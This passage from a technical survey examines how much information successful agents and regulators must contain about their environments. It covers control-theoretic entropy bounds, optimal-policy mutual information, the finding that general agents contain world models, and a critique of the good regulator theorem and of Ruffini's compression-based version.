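Suppose the environment's moves are a fixed list of 10,000 coin flips. An agent can win every round by storing the opposite of the list, which takes 10,000 bits. The simple agent in the theorem follows a short rule whose output happens to differ from the list in 5,050 places. The bound on the agent's complexity rises with the number of wins required. A coin-tossing agent wins 6,000 or more rounds with probability about 2^(−296), so the theorem gives a bound of about 300 bits for that target. It wins all 10,000 rounds with probability 2^(−10,000), so the bound for that target is about 10,000 bits, the length of the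 list.

### Games of survival

The argument fails when winning means never losing. Epstein constructs a game in which the agent plays a 0 or a 1 in every round and the environment searches for short programs that print the agent's sequence so far. The agent loses if the environment finds a program more than d bits shorter than the sequence. The search gets more time in each round, so the environment eventually finds any such program.

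With d = 10, a coin-tossing agent survives forever with probability above 1,023/1,024, because so few sequences ever become that compressible. But every computable deterministic agent eventually loses. Its moves can be described by its program and the number of rounds, and this description grows only logarithmically, while the sequence grows by one bit each round. So even a winning probability above 99.9 per cent for a randomised agent does not imply that any computable deterministic agent wins.

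This depends on the game having no end. If the agent only has to survive a million rounds, a short program can work out what the environment will have checked by then and play a sequence that passes, though the program must run for longer than the environment's search.

### Two measures of how rare winners are

Theorem 3 bounds the complexity of a simple winner by the information I(A:E) that a known winner shares with the environment, while the main term in the derandomisation bound is log(1/p). In the earlier example, 4,096 of 2^20 agents succeed, and a typical winner shares 8 bits with the environment. An agent picked at random succeeds with probability 4,096/2^20 = 1/256, so log(1/p) is also 8 bits. In general, if 2^w of 2^n equally complex agents succeed, identifying a winner takes n bits without the environment and w bits with it, so log(1/p) and the shared information of a typical winner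 are both n − w.

Similar reasoning applies when agents differ in complexity. Suppose the winners have a total weight of 2^(−s) under the universal prior. Given E, we can discard the other agents and multiply the winners' weights by 2^s, so that they add up to 1. By the coding theorem, every winner then has a description about s bits shorter than without E, so it shares at least about s bits with E. A winner drawn at random according to the new weights will usually share little more than that.

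Epstein combines the two quantities in one bound. For any randomised agent A that wins against a deterministic E with probability p, some deterministic winner has complexity at most

I(A:E) + log(1/p) + I(E:H),

up to the logarithmic error. The table applies the first two terms to the lock that accepts one code in 1,024. The values are approximate and in bits.

| Agent | I(A:E) | log(1/p) | Sum |
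|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every digit | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Picks at random from 32 stored codes, one of which works | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Enters a random code that works | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Enters a random code that works, and could recite the lock's rule | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

In the first three rows, any information the agent lacks about the lock lowers its chance of success. The last agent has information it doesn't use, so its sum exceeds the rarity of winners.

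Epstein also gives a version that doesn't start from a particular agent. It averages the chance of winning across all randomised agents, weighted by the universal prior, and its main term is the logarithm of 1 over that average. This term is almost the same as Hernández-Orallo's difficulty based on random draws of policies.

No program can compute I(A:E), but anyone who can restart the game can estimate p. If a coin-tossing agent wins 1,000 out of 1,024,000 games, the estimate of log(1/p) is 10 bits, with a standard error of about 0.05. The length of the agent's program gives an upper bound on K(A). The information about H and the constant in the logarithmic error remain unknown, so the estimate doesn't provide a guaranteed number of bits. Wins also can't be too rare, since a trillion games would produce only about one win if p were 2^(−40).

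## How much information about its environment must an optimal policy contain?

Epstein and Betke's theorems give an upper bound on the complexity of the simplest successful agent. The earliest lower bounds on the information an agent needs about its environment use Shannon's mutual information, with a probability distribution over the environment's states or over whole environments.

### What a controller gains by looking

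Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state with one action. A blind, or "open-loop", controller acts without observing the state, as a hand brake does. A sighted, or "closed-loop", controller observes the state first. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the action. The entropy that a sighted controller removes, H(X) − H(X′), satisfies

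ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most that any blind controller can remove. Each bit of observation therefore buys at most one bit of additional reduction. Touchette and Lloyd chose entropy because holding a system near a target means confining it to a few states. They acknowledge that control requires more than this, since the states also have to be the right ones.

In the simplest example, the system is a single bit, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A blind controller removes no entropy, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a flip. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help either. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows when the action shares 1 bit of information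 with the state. If there were a third action, "set to 0", a blind controller could also remove the whole bit of entropy.

The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. As Touchette and Lloyd (2004) explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a controller that has made its observation acts blindly on whatever uncertainty remains. Knowing C can't raise the entropy of X′, so

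H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X′|C) = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X′|C)].

The term in square brackets is the average reduction from applying a fixed action to the remaining uncertainty, and this can't exceed ΔH_open.

For the bound to hold, ΔH_open must be the largest entropy reduction that a blind action can achieve from any initial distribution, including those that could remain after an observation. Suppose the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. One action moves 1 to 0 and leaves the other states unchanged. The other moves 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 and 1 to 2 and 3. Either action, taken blindly, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows only whether the state is below 2 can always reach 0, so it removes 2 bits of entropy with 1 bit of information. If ΔH_open were only the 0.5 bits that a blind action removes from this distribution, the bound would be 1.5 bits and the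 controller would exceed it. But if the state were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first action would remove 1 bit blindly, so ΔH_open is 1 and the controller's 2 bits equal the bound.

A controller also needs information to hold a chaotic system steady. Suppose every available action doubles the range of states that the system could be in. A controller that observes nothing loses one bit of precision per step, so a controller that keeps the range constant must observe at least one bit per step. The theorem covers only a single action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for repeated actions on physical systems.

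In all these cases, the controller gets the information through its sensor. The policy "flip a 1, leave a 0" takes only a few instructions, no matter how many bits it removes over a long run. The bound concerns what actions reveal about the current state, so it doesn't set a minimum on how much information the policy contains about the environment's rules. It also concerns averages, unlike Ruffini's theorem about regulators, which applies to individual objects.

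### The information in one optimal policy

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much information a policy contains about its environment's rules. Their environment has n states and m actions. Each combination of state and action has its own transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each state next. The reward depends only on the state. The agent sees the state exactly, has no memory and doesn't randomise, so its policy is a table with one action for each state, and there are m^n such tables.

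An observer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, and considers all possible values of them equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. Writing X for the environment and Π for its optimal policy, Harwood and colleagues proved that the observer gains exactly

I(X;Π) = n log m

bits of information about the environment, with logarithms to base 2. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. The agent may maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, a total in which later rewards count for less, or its long-run average. With 10 states and 4 actions, the result is 20 bits, which is the full length of the policy's table.

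One example has three states and two actions, a and b. There are eight policies, from aaa to bbb, where aba means taking b in state 2 and a in the other states. An environment consists of six lists, one for each pair of state and action, and each list gives the probabilities of moving to the three states. Since each list adds up to 1, there are 12 free numbers. The optimal policy carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about these numbers if each policy is optimal in the same share of environments and ties almost never happen.

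To show that the shares are equal, Harwood and colleagues swap the effects of actions. Take the policies aaa and aba, which differ only in state 2:

1. Start with any environment in which aaa is optimal. Exchange the lists of probabilities for a and b in state 2.
2. In the new environment, aba moves between states exactly as aaa did in the old one, so it earns the same reward. Every other policy also has a counterpart with the same reward, which takes the other action in state 2. If some policy beat aba in the new environment, its counterpart would have beaten aaa in the old one. So aba is optimal.
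3. The exchange only reorders the numbers that describe an environment, and doing it twice restores the original. It therefore preserves volume, and the environments in which aaa is optimal take up as much space as those in which aba is.

The same argument works for any two policies, with one exchange for each state in which they differ. The argument requires that a policy aff 

ects the reward only through its movement between states. If action a lowered the reward by using fuel and b didn't, a would still do so after the two actions' effects on movement were exchanged. Harwood and colleagues leave such rewards for later work.

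Ties are rare for a different reason. Over a fixed number of steps, the difference between two policies' rewards is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. For the other two ways of adding up rewards, it is a real analytic function, which is similarly smooth. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots. With 12 variables, the roots can form curves and surfaces, but these have no volume. So if two policies earn different rewards in even one environment, they tie in only a negligible share of environments.

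In one such environment, there is a state where the two policies take different actions. The first policy's action there leads to the state with the highest reward, and every other action in every state leads to a random state, so the first policy earns more. Three states and two actions give 28 pairs of policies, and 28 sets without volume still have no volume when combined. The one exception is an agent that takes only one step and can't start in some states, because the entries for those states in its table then make no difference.

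Once the observer knows the optimal policy, only an eighth of the possible environments remain, which is a gain of 3 bits.

These bits are comparisons between actions. Suppose there are only two states, and state 2 has the higher reward. Before learning the policy, the observer's average estimate of the chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 1/2 for both action a and action b. If the optimal policy takes a in state 1, the estimate rises to 2/3 for a and falls to 1/3 for b. The observer has gained one bit from this entry in the table, but either probability could still be almost anything.

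The result depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Harwood and colleagues show that other priors also give n log m, provided that the actions in each state are interchangeable under them. No prior can give more, because there are only m^n policies, but many give less. If the observer already thinks that a has a 90 per cent chance of being the better action in each of the three states, independently, the policy carries only 1.4 bits. If the agent can't tell the three states apart, its only policies are aaa and bbb, so the better one carries at most 1 bit.

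### Most optimal policies are complex

Harwood and colleagues leave a version for algorithmic mutual information to future work, but we can already infer a consequence for Kolmogorov complexity from their theorem and the counting argument for strings. Under the uniform prior, the optimal policy is equally likely to be any of the m^n tables, and hardly any of them has a description much shorter than n log m bits. So with a million states and four actions, the optimal policy for a randomly chosen environment almost certainly has a complexity close to two million bits.

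Nearly all of those bits are also algorithmic information about the environment. Shannon's measure and the algorithmic one agree on average when the probability distribution is simple, as it is here if the reward is simple and the transition probabilities are rounded to a fixed number of digits. For a typical optimal policy, I(A:E) is then also about n log m, so Epstein and Betke's bound doesn't guarantee that a simpler optimal policy exists.

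Much of this complexity may add very little reward. Suppose there are 10,000 states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0, and four actions whose transition probabilities are drawn from the uniform prior. Each action can lead to thousands of states, so its chance of reaching a state with reward 1 is close to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.005 between actions. The best of the four actions has, on average, a chance about 0.005 higher than the first. An agent that always takes the first action therefore gets an average reward of about 0.500 per step, while the optimal policy gets about 0.505.

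The optimal policy needs about 20,000 bits, most of which record small differences between actions, while the simple rule needs only a few bits. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, this environment would be among the easiest by Hernández-Orallo's measures. Harwood and colleagues also leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain in general.

Accepting less reward does not always reduce the information a policy must contain, because in some environments a single mistake loses all the reward. For example, an agent might have to pass through a row of 10 rooms to reach a treasure. Each room has four doors, one leading onward and three leading back to the first room. If the right doors are chosen at random, there are 4^10 equally likely solutions. An agent without memory that has one wrong door in its table will take it every time and never reach the treasure. Any table that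 gets any reward must therefore contain all 20 bits of information about the right doors.

An agent with memory doesn't need those bits in its program. It can try the doors in turn and remember which ones sent it back, opening at most 30 wrong doors. If the treasure room leads back to the start and the agent can collect the treasure repeatedly, those mistakes don't affect its long-run average. A short program that contains nothing about the doors then does as well as the optimal table. The minimum of n log m bits applies to fixed tables, and an agent that learns can hold the same information in its memory instead.

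### An agent with many goals

A policy for a single reward does not determine most of the transition probabilities. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed that all of these probabilities can be approximated from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals. Their environments also have a finite number of states, which the agent sees exactly. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

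The agent receives a goal as an additional input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach state 3, then be in state 1 at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. For example, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth d if it achieves every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

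Suppose that such an agent is deterministic, and let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof is a procedure for getting the estimate. Someone gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent must visit the state and take the action 100 times. The first alternative requires at most r of these trials to lead to the chosen next state, and the second requires more than r. The agent must also announce its choice by starting with one of two different actions. Each trial takes two sub-goals and the announcement takes one, so the depth is 201. If P is 0.3, the alternatives have these probabilities of success:

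| r | At most r successes | More than r successes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

An optimal agent chooses the second alternative up to r = 29 and the first from r = 30, which gives an estimate of 30/100. An agent with a failure rate of 20 per cent can make mistakes only when the two probabilities are close, so its first switch must come at 29, 30 or 31. The general formula gives a looser error bound of about 0.05. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions gives the rest of the transition probabilities.

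Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent still reveals a probability of 0.3 to within 0.015 if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 20,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Even an optimal agent at depth 201 may leave an error of 0.003 in a probability of 0.001, three times the probability. So an agent may do well without having learned about unlikely transitions.

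Requiring the agent to meet the same standard for every goal is demanding, and Richens and colleagues tested what happens without this requirement. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small environment.

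The theorem requires goals with depth. Richens and colleagues also proved that an optimal agent whose goals concern only the next state need not reveal any limits on the transition probabilities. For example, if all actions have the same effect, an agent that always takes the first one is optimal for every such goal, whatever that effect is.

This is consistent with the n log m theorem, even though that theorem also covers agents that maximise reward over a single step, provided that they might start in any state. The theorem measures information on average over a prior, and the information consists of comparisons between actions. Knowing that action a is better than action b changes the odds without ruling out any particular value for either. Goals with many steps let an observer compare an action's effect with a known number, such as 30 successes in 100 trials, instead of with the unknown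 effect of another action.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that is optimal for one reward carries at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits of information. An agent that handles many deep goals well carries much more, because its policy reveals each of the environment's 1,900 free transition probabilities to some precision.

This also implies a minimum for the Kolmogorov complexity of a general agent, though Richens and colleagues don't state it that way. Their procedure is a fixed program that turns the agent's policy into a model of the environment. The agent's complexity must therefore be at least that of the simplest equally accurate model, minus the length of the procedure and its settings. The agent need not be much more complex than a model, because a program that contains the transition probabilities and searches for the best plan can pursue any of the goals.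 The simplest general agent is thus about as complex as a model of its environment, so it can be very simple if the environment's rules are simple.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate δ is below one half. The proof needs this condition because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success. At δ = 1/2, it could answer every question this way and reveal nothing about its environment.

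If the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the two alternatives' probabilities of success are far enough apart. An observer who knows how likely the agent is to choose each alternative can detect this preference. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.3, 100 trials and a failure rate of 20 per cent, the maximum error is about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a deterministic agent.

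Cifuentes also found a smaller set of goals that suffices for deterministic agents. The original goals combine an enormous number of sequences, since 30 successes in 100 trials can occur in many orders. Cifuentes's goals combine only two: the transition happens several times in a row, or it fails several times in a row. For example, an optimal agent with P = 0.3 prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to a single success, but prefers a single success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices show that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. As the number of trials N grows, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, which is faster than the 1/√N of the original method.

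The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe the state, even if all states look the same to them and they never know where they are. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the agent to know this, because they have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit the right state and take the right action as often as necessary. Its only real decision is the first one, when it bets on one of two alternatives. To bet well, it needs to have the transition probabilities, or something equivalent, built in, because it can't learn them by observation.

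This result depends on defining goals in terms of the true states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If goals concern only what the agent observes and all states look the same, the transition probabilities don't affect its success, and nobody can recover them from an optimal policy. A time limit might also invalidate the result, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) investigates extensions to random policies and partial observation.

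### What the agent itself represents

An observer may be able to extract information about the environment from a policy even if the agent never uses it in that form. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent plans with that model. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about how an agent stores its n log m bits. The agent structure problem is the separate question of whether successful behaviour requires a particular internal structure.

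For a single reward, the information depends on knowing that the policy is optimal. Suppose someone fills in the table for three states and two actions by tossing a coin for each state. The table has a one in eight chance of being optimal. If it is, an observer who is told so learns 3 bits about the environment, the same as from a table that someone worked out carefully. The coin tosses were independent of the environment, so the information comes from being told that the table is optimal.

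Luck is a much less plausible explanation for an agent with many goals. In the example with 100 trials, r can take 101 values from 0 to 100, and an agent that answered each question by tossing a coin would have a probability of 2^(−101) of getting them all right. A general agent must therefore have obtained its answers from the environment, either through its own learning or through its designer. But it could store the answers as a list with one action for each goal. The observer can calculate the transition probabilities from that list, even if the agent only looks up the next entry.

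## Does successful regulation show that the regulator shares information with the world?

The procedures that recover transition probabilities from a policy work only for agents with many goals. Conant and Ashby (1970) made a much broader claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is an agent that holds some outcome steady, and they claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates (be isomorphic to it). They concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

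### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their theorem is much weaker than that. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay by Alfred Harwood, reconstructs it. The system is in a random state S, the regulator sees S and responds with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible and doesn't randomise unnecessarily. The theorem is that a good regulator's response is a function of the system's state, so it always responds to the same state in the same way.

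Suppose there are three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always brings about outcome 1. In the third it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 2. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always brings about outcome 1 in the third state too, the entropy falls to zero. In general, moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never randomises between different outcomes. The second condition also rules out randomising between responses that lead to the same outcome.

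A function of the state need not be a model of it. If one response produces the desired outcome in every state, the good regulator always gives that response, which therefore carries no information about the state. The definition of success is also odd, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F has a very low outcome entropy and so counts as good.

The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out. One reader of Harwood's essay objected that this excludes thermostats, which measure the room's temperature (the outcome) and not the weather that disturbs it. Harwood replied that the set-up describes a single time step and that one can chain several steps together. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in artificial life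 have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its original set-up.

Control theory has a similar rigorous result, called the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s that a controller can perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose a heater's power is proportional to how far the room is below 20°C. In steady cold weather the room needs steady heat, but this heater gives none at exactly 20°C, so the room settles below that. A controller that also adds up past errors can keep supplying heat after the error has reached zero. The part that keeps this running total is an integrator, which can generate constant signals like the disturbance the controller has to cancel. To cancel a disturbance that rises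 and falls regularly, a controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. The principle is most precise for linear systems whose rules don't change over time, and for controllers that must keep working if the system differs slightly from its specification. Nonlinear systems need further conditions.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini replaced both notions of a model with algorithmic mutual information. In his set-up, a regulator A and a world E are deterministic programs that interact for N steps, and the world produces a readout of N bits. He compares this readout with the one the world produces when the regulator is off, meaning that it sends only zeros. If a is the complexity of the readout with the regulator on and b its complexity with the regulator off, the gap is

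D = b − a.

A regulator is good if D is positive. All complexities are conditional on N, so stating the number of steps costs nothing.

The theorem concerns somebody who sees the "on" readout x and wonders which world and regulator produced it. Before the observation, each program of L bits has a weight of 2^(−L). After it, the probability of a particular pair is at most

C × 2^(I(A:E) − D),

where C is a constant. The version that Ruffini published in February 2026 has the same theorem and proof. The proof has five steps:

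1. Programs that don't print x drop out. The others keep their relative weights, which the observer divides by their sum, m(x). By the coding theorem, m(x) is about 2^(−a), so a program of L bits that prints x has a probability of about 2^(a−L).
2. A fixed routine can take a description of the pair, simulate the interaction and print x. The pair therefore corresponds to a program of about K(E,A) bits and has a probability of about 2^(a−K(E,A)).
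3. By the definition of mutual information, K(E,A) = K(E) + K(A) − I(A:E).
4. The world alone determines the "off" readout, because the regulator then sends only zeros. So K(E) is at least b, up to a constant.
5. The exponent in step 2 is therefore at most a − b − K(A) + I(A:E), which equals I(A:E) − D − K(A). Since K(A) can't be negative, leaving it out gives the theorem.

Ruffini reads the result as evidence for shared information, since the bound halves with every bit by which I(A:E) falls short of D. But I(A:E) can't be much larger than K(A), so a regulator needs at least about D bits to share D bits with the world. The last step leaves out K(A), which hides how the regulator's own complexity affects the bound. The table gives the exponents of both bounds for a gap of 1,000 bits, ignoring constants.

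| Regulator | K(A) | I(A:E) | Exponent without K(A) | Exponent with K(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unrelated to the world | 10 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,010 |
| Long, entirely about the world | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Long, unrelated to the world | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −2,000 |

The second regulator seems to have a 1,000-bit advantage over the first when the bound leaves out K(A), but only a 10-bit advantage under the bound that includes it, which Ruffini mentions as slightly sharper. This is because K(A) − I(A:E) is K(A|E), the information in the regulator that can't be worked out from the world. The sharper bound penalises this information, and a short regulator has very little of it.

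### The thermostat

Ruffini's main example is a home thermostat that switches the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. The thermostat doesn't meet the standard set by the internal model principle, because it has no integrator and the temperature keeps swinging around the target. It is still a good regulator in Ruffini's sense, because a temperature that swings regularly within a narrow band is easier to describe than one that follows the weather.

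Suppose a sensor records the temperature every minute for a week, 10,080 readings in all. With the thermostat off, each reading takes 3 bits to describe, for a total of 30,240 bits. With the thermostat on, each takes half a bit, for a total of 5,040 bits. The gap is 25,200 bits. But the thermostat's rule takes only 200 bits to describe, so it can't share more than about 200 bits of information with the room, the heater and the weather. Over four weeks, the gap grows to 100,800 bits, while the rule stays the same.

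The thermostat shares some information with the world. Ruffini's examples are that heating raises the temperature and that the room warms and cools slowly. A thermostat connected to a cooler would need the opposite rule, so the choice of rule accounts for about one bit. The size of the temperature band may reflect how fast the room responds, which would add a few more bits. These few bits are consistent with Ruffini's definition of an internal model, which requires only that I(A:E) be above zero, but they are far fewer than 25,200.

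The thermostat gets nearly all the information it needs about the weather through its sensor. Touchette and Lloyd's bound counts that kind of information, whereas I(A:E) counts only what the regulator's program contains from the start. Even when the temperature becomes steady, most of the information about the weather remains in the record of when the heater ran, since the heater has to run longer in colder hours.

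### From one pair to all pairs

The theorem limits the probability of each pair separately. For the thermostat and its world, the limit is C × 2^(−25,000), which isn't surprising, since any world that contains a particular week of weather is improbable in detail. Ruffini goes further and claims that, for some constant C′, the total probability of all pairs with I(A:E) ≤ D − k is at most

C′ × 2^(−k).

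If this were true, anyone who saw the two temperature records could be almost certain that the thermostat contained about 25,000 bits of information about its world. The thermostat alone doesn't refute the claim, because something very improbable under the universal prior can still exist. But Ruffini presents the claim as a consequence of the theorem without adding up the pairs, and there may be exponentially many of them.

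A simple family of worlds shows that the sum can be too large. Each world contains its own list of 1,000 coin flips. The world prints the list if the regulator's first signal is 0, and prints 1,000 zeros if it is 1. The regulator always sends 1. It takes about 10 bits to describe this regulator, so it shares at most about 10 bits with the world, yet for almost every list the gap is close to 1,000 bits.

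Each such pair has a probability of at most C × 2^(−990), as the theorem requires. But there are 2^1000 lists, so adding up these limits gives C × 2^10, which doesn't limit the total. To estimate the actual total, suppose that describing the rule of these worlds and the regulator takes 60 bits. Each pair then has a weight of about 2^(−1060), and all of them together have a weight of about 2^(−60). If the readout of zeros has a complexity of 20 bits, the probability of the whole family is about 2^(−40) after the observation. This probability stays the same for lists of a million flips, while Ruffini's limit would fall to about C′ × 2^(−999,990), a difference that no constant C′ can make up for. Taking into account that the "off" readout was complex makes the family more probable, because it excludes other explanations.

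Another family of worlds does require shared information. The world compares each signal with the next flip on its list and prints 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The regulator contains the same list and sends it. This family also has 2^1000 members, and a joint description of world and regulator needs the list only once, so the family's total weight also depends only on the number of bits that describe the rules. Which family is more probable depends on a few dozen bits, which could favor either one on different machines. A larger gap doesn't change which is more probable.

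Ruffini makes a similar mistake in an appendix about program length. He claims that all programs for x at least k bits longer than the shortest one have a total probability of order 2^(−k). A single program k bits longer does have about 2^(−k) times the shortest program's weight, but there can be many long programs. For example, a program can print x and ignore k further bits, which can take 2^k different values. Specifying k takes about 2 log k bits, so these programs together have about 1/k² of the shortest program's weight. For k = 100, that is one part in 10,000, whereas 2^(−100) is about one part in 10^30.

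### The prior and the "off" switch

The factor 2^(I(A:E)) in the theorem comes from the prior. Before any observation, a pair of world and regulator has weight 2^(−K(E,A)), so for given complexities of the two, each shared bit doubles this weight. Observing x then removes the pairs that don't print x and rescales the rest equally. If an engineer had chosen the regulator without any knowledge of the world, the appropriate prior would be 2^(−K(E)) × 2^(−K(A)), and the factor would be missing.

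The gap also depends on what counts as "off". In the first family of worlds, a regulator that always sends 1 has a gap of almost 1,000 bits because "off" means sending zeros. If "off" meant sending ones, the same regulator would have no gap, and one that always sends 0 would have a gap of almost −1,000 bits. Ruffini describes a world that prints zeros if the regulator's first signals are all 0 and a random string otherwise. He uses it to show that a readout can be simple even if regulator and world share almost nothing. But a switched-off regulator also sends zeros, so his example has no gap. It would have a large gap if the first signals had to be ones instead.

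Whether a thermostat counts as a good regulator depends just as much on the choice of readout. If we record the heater instead of the temperature, the readout is all zeros when the thermostat is off and follows the weather when it is on. The thermostat then makes the readout more complex, so it counts as a bad regulator.

Since no program can compute the gap, Ruffini suggests estimating it by compressing both readouts with the same compressor. He recommends repeating the runs and comparing the regulator with an all-zero one and a random one. A compressor can still greatly overstate the gap, because it may miss a pattern in the "off" readout, such as the digits of pi.

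### How much does success show?

Ruffini describes a special case in which a simple readout does prove that the regulator shares information with the world. If somebody can reconstruct the regulator A from the world E and the readout x, then K(A|E) is at most about K(x), so I(A:E) is at least about K(A) − K(x). The second family of worlds is an example, because the list and the readout together reveal every signal the regulator sent. If the regulator takes 1,000 bits to describe and the readout takes 20, the regulator and the world share at least about 980 bits.

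This no longer holds if the regulator can see each flip before it responds. A regulator that copies what it sees produces the same signals and the same gap, but its program is only a few dozen bits long. Many programs could have produced those signals, so nobody can reconstruct this one from them.

The earlier argument about rare winners gives a more general lower bound. Once a compressor and a required gap are fixed, anyone who has the world can check whether a regulator succeeds. If the successful regulators have total weight 2^(−s) under the universal prior, each shares at least about s bits with the world. Here s measures how rare success is among regulators, and it can be far smaller than the gap. The table gives rough values in bits, using the illustrative numbers for the thermostat.

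| World | A successful regulator | Gap | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints its list unless the first signal is 1 | Always sends 1 | 1,000 | a few at most |
| Compares signals with a hidden list | Contains the list | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Shows each flip, then compares | Copies what it sees | 1,000 | a few dozen at most |
| Heated room | Thermostat | 25,200 | 200 at most |

In the last two rows, s is limited because the regulator alone contributes at least 2^(−K(A)) to the total weight. So a very simple regulator can produce a gap of any size, but its success can never show that it shares more information with the world than its program contains.

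### Goals that are not simple

Ruffini concludes that a good regulator behaves as if its goal were to make the readout as simple as possible. Many goals don't call for simplicity. A composer, for example, wants a rich piece of music. An agent could also meet the goal of a simple readout by breaking the sensor so that it always reads zero. Ruffini avoids part of the problem by letting the readout record the error relative to a target. If an orchestra plays a complex score perfectly, the record of its errors is all zeros, although somebody still has to choose the target.

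John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that compression can represent far more goals if the agent's preferences determine the code. An efficient code for a probability distribution P uses −log P(x) bits for outcome x, so likely outcomes get short codes. For a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, choose P so that

log P(x) = αu(x) + β,

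where α is any positive number and β makes the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome with a higher utility then has a shorter code, and an agent that minimises the expected code length also maximises expected utility.

Suppose a wall can have no holes, one hole or two holes, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With α = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the codes take about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. The wall with no holes has the longest code because it has the lowest utility for the agent.

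The expected code length is the entropy of the outcome plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution of outcomes differs from P. Wentworth therefore describes the agent as making the world more predictable and more like a chosen model. These two aims can conflict. Encoding the outcome takes 1.4 bits on average if the agent matches P exactly, but only 0.8 if it always makes two holes. Matching the model is therefore the best policy only if the entropy is constant, although Wentworth notes that one can always make it constant by adding variables to the description of the world.

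If the number of holes has no limit, the probabilities can't add up to 1, because every additional hole doubles the weight. Wentworth therefore sets a limit and then raises it. As the limit rises, every code gets longer without end, but the difference between the codes for any two outcomes stays the same, and the agent's choices depend only on these differences.

This answers the objection that goals need not be simple outcomes, but it doesn't extend Ruffini's theorem to those goals. Step 4 of his proof requires the "off" readout to have high Kolmogorov complexity, so that the world must be complex too. In Wentworth's sense, an outcome may have a long code simply because the agent dislikes it. The code length is also arbitrary, because α can be any positive number. With α = 1,000, the code is about 2,000 bits long for the smooth wall and almost zero bits long for the wall with two holes.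 An agent that drills the two holes therefore shortens the code by about 2,000 bits, even though a few instructions can describe both the wall and the agent.

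## How does learning change an agent's complexity, and what can a simple agent learn?

A thermostat can respond to weeks of weather with a 200-bit rule because it gets the temperature from a sensor. An agent that learns also keeps some of what it observes, so its memory can become far more complex than its program.

Suppose somebody sets a lock's code by tossing a coin 40 times. In each cycle, an agent can enter one complete code and earns a reward of 1 whenever the lock opens. One agent has the code built into its program, another tries every code in numerical order, and a third reads the code from a note next to the lock.

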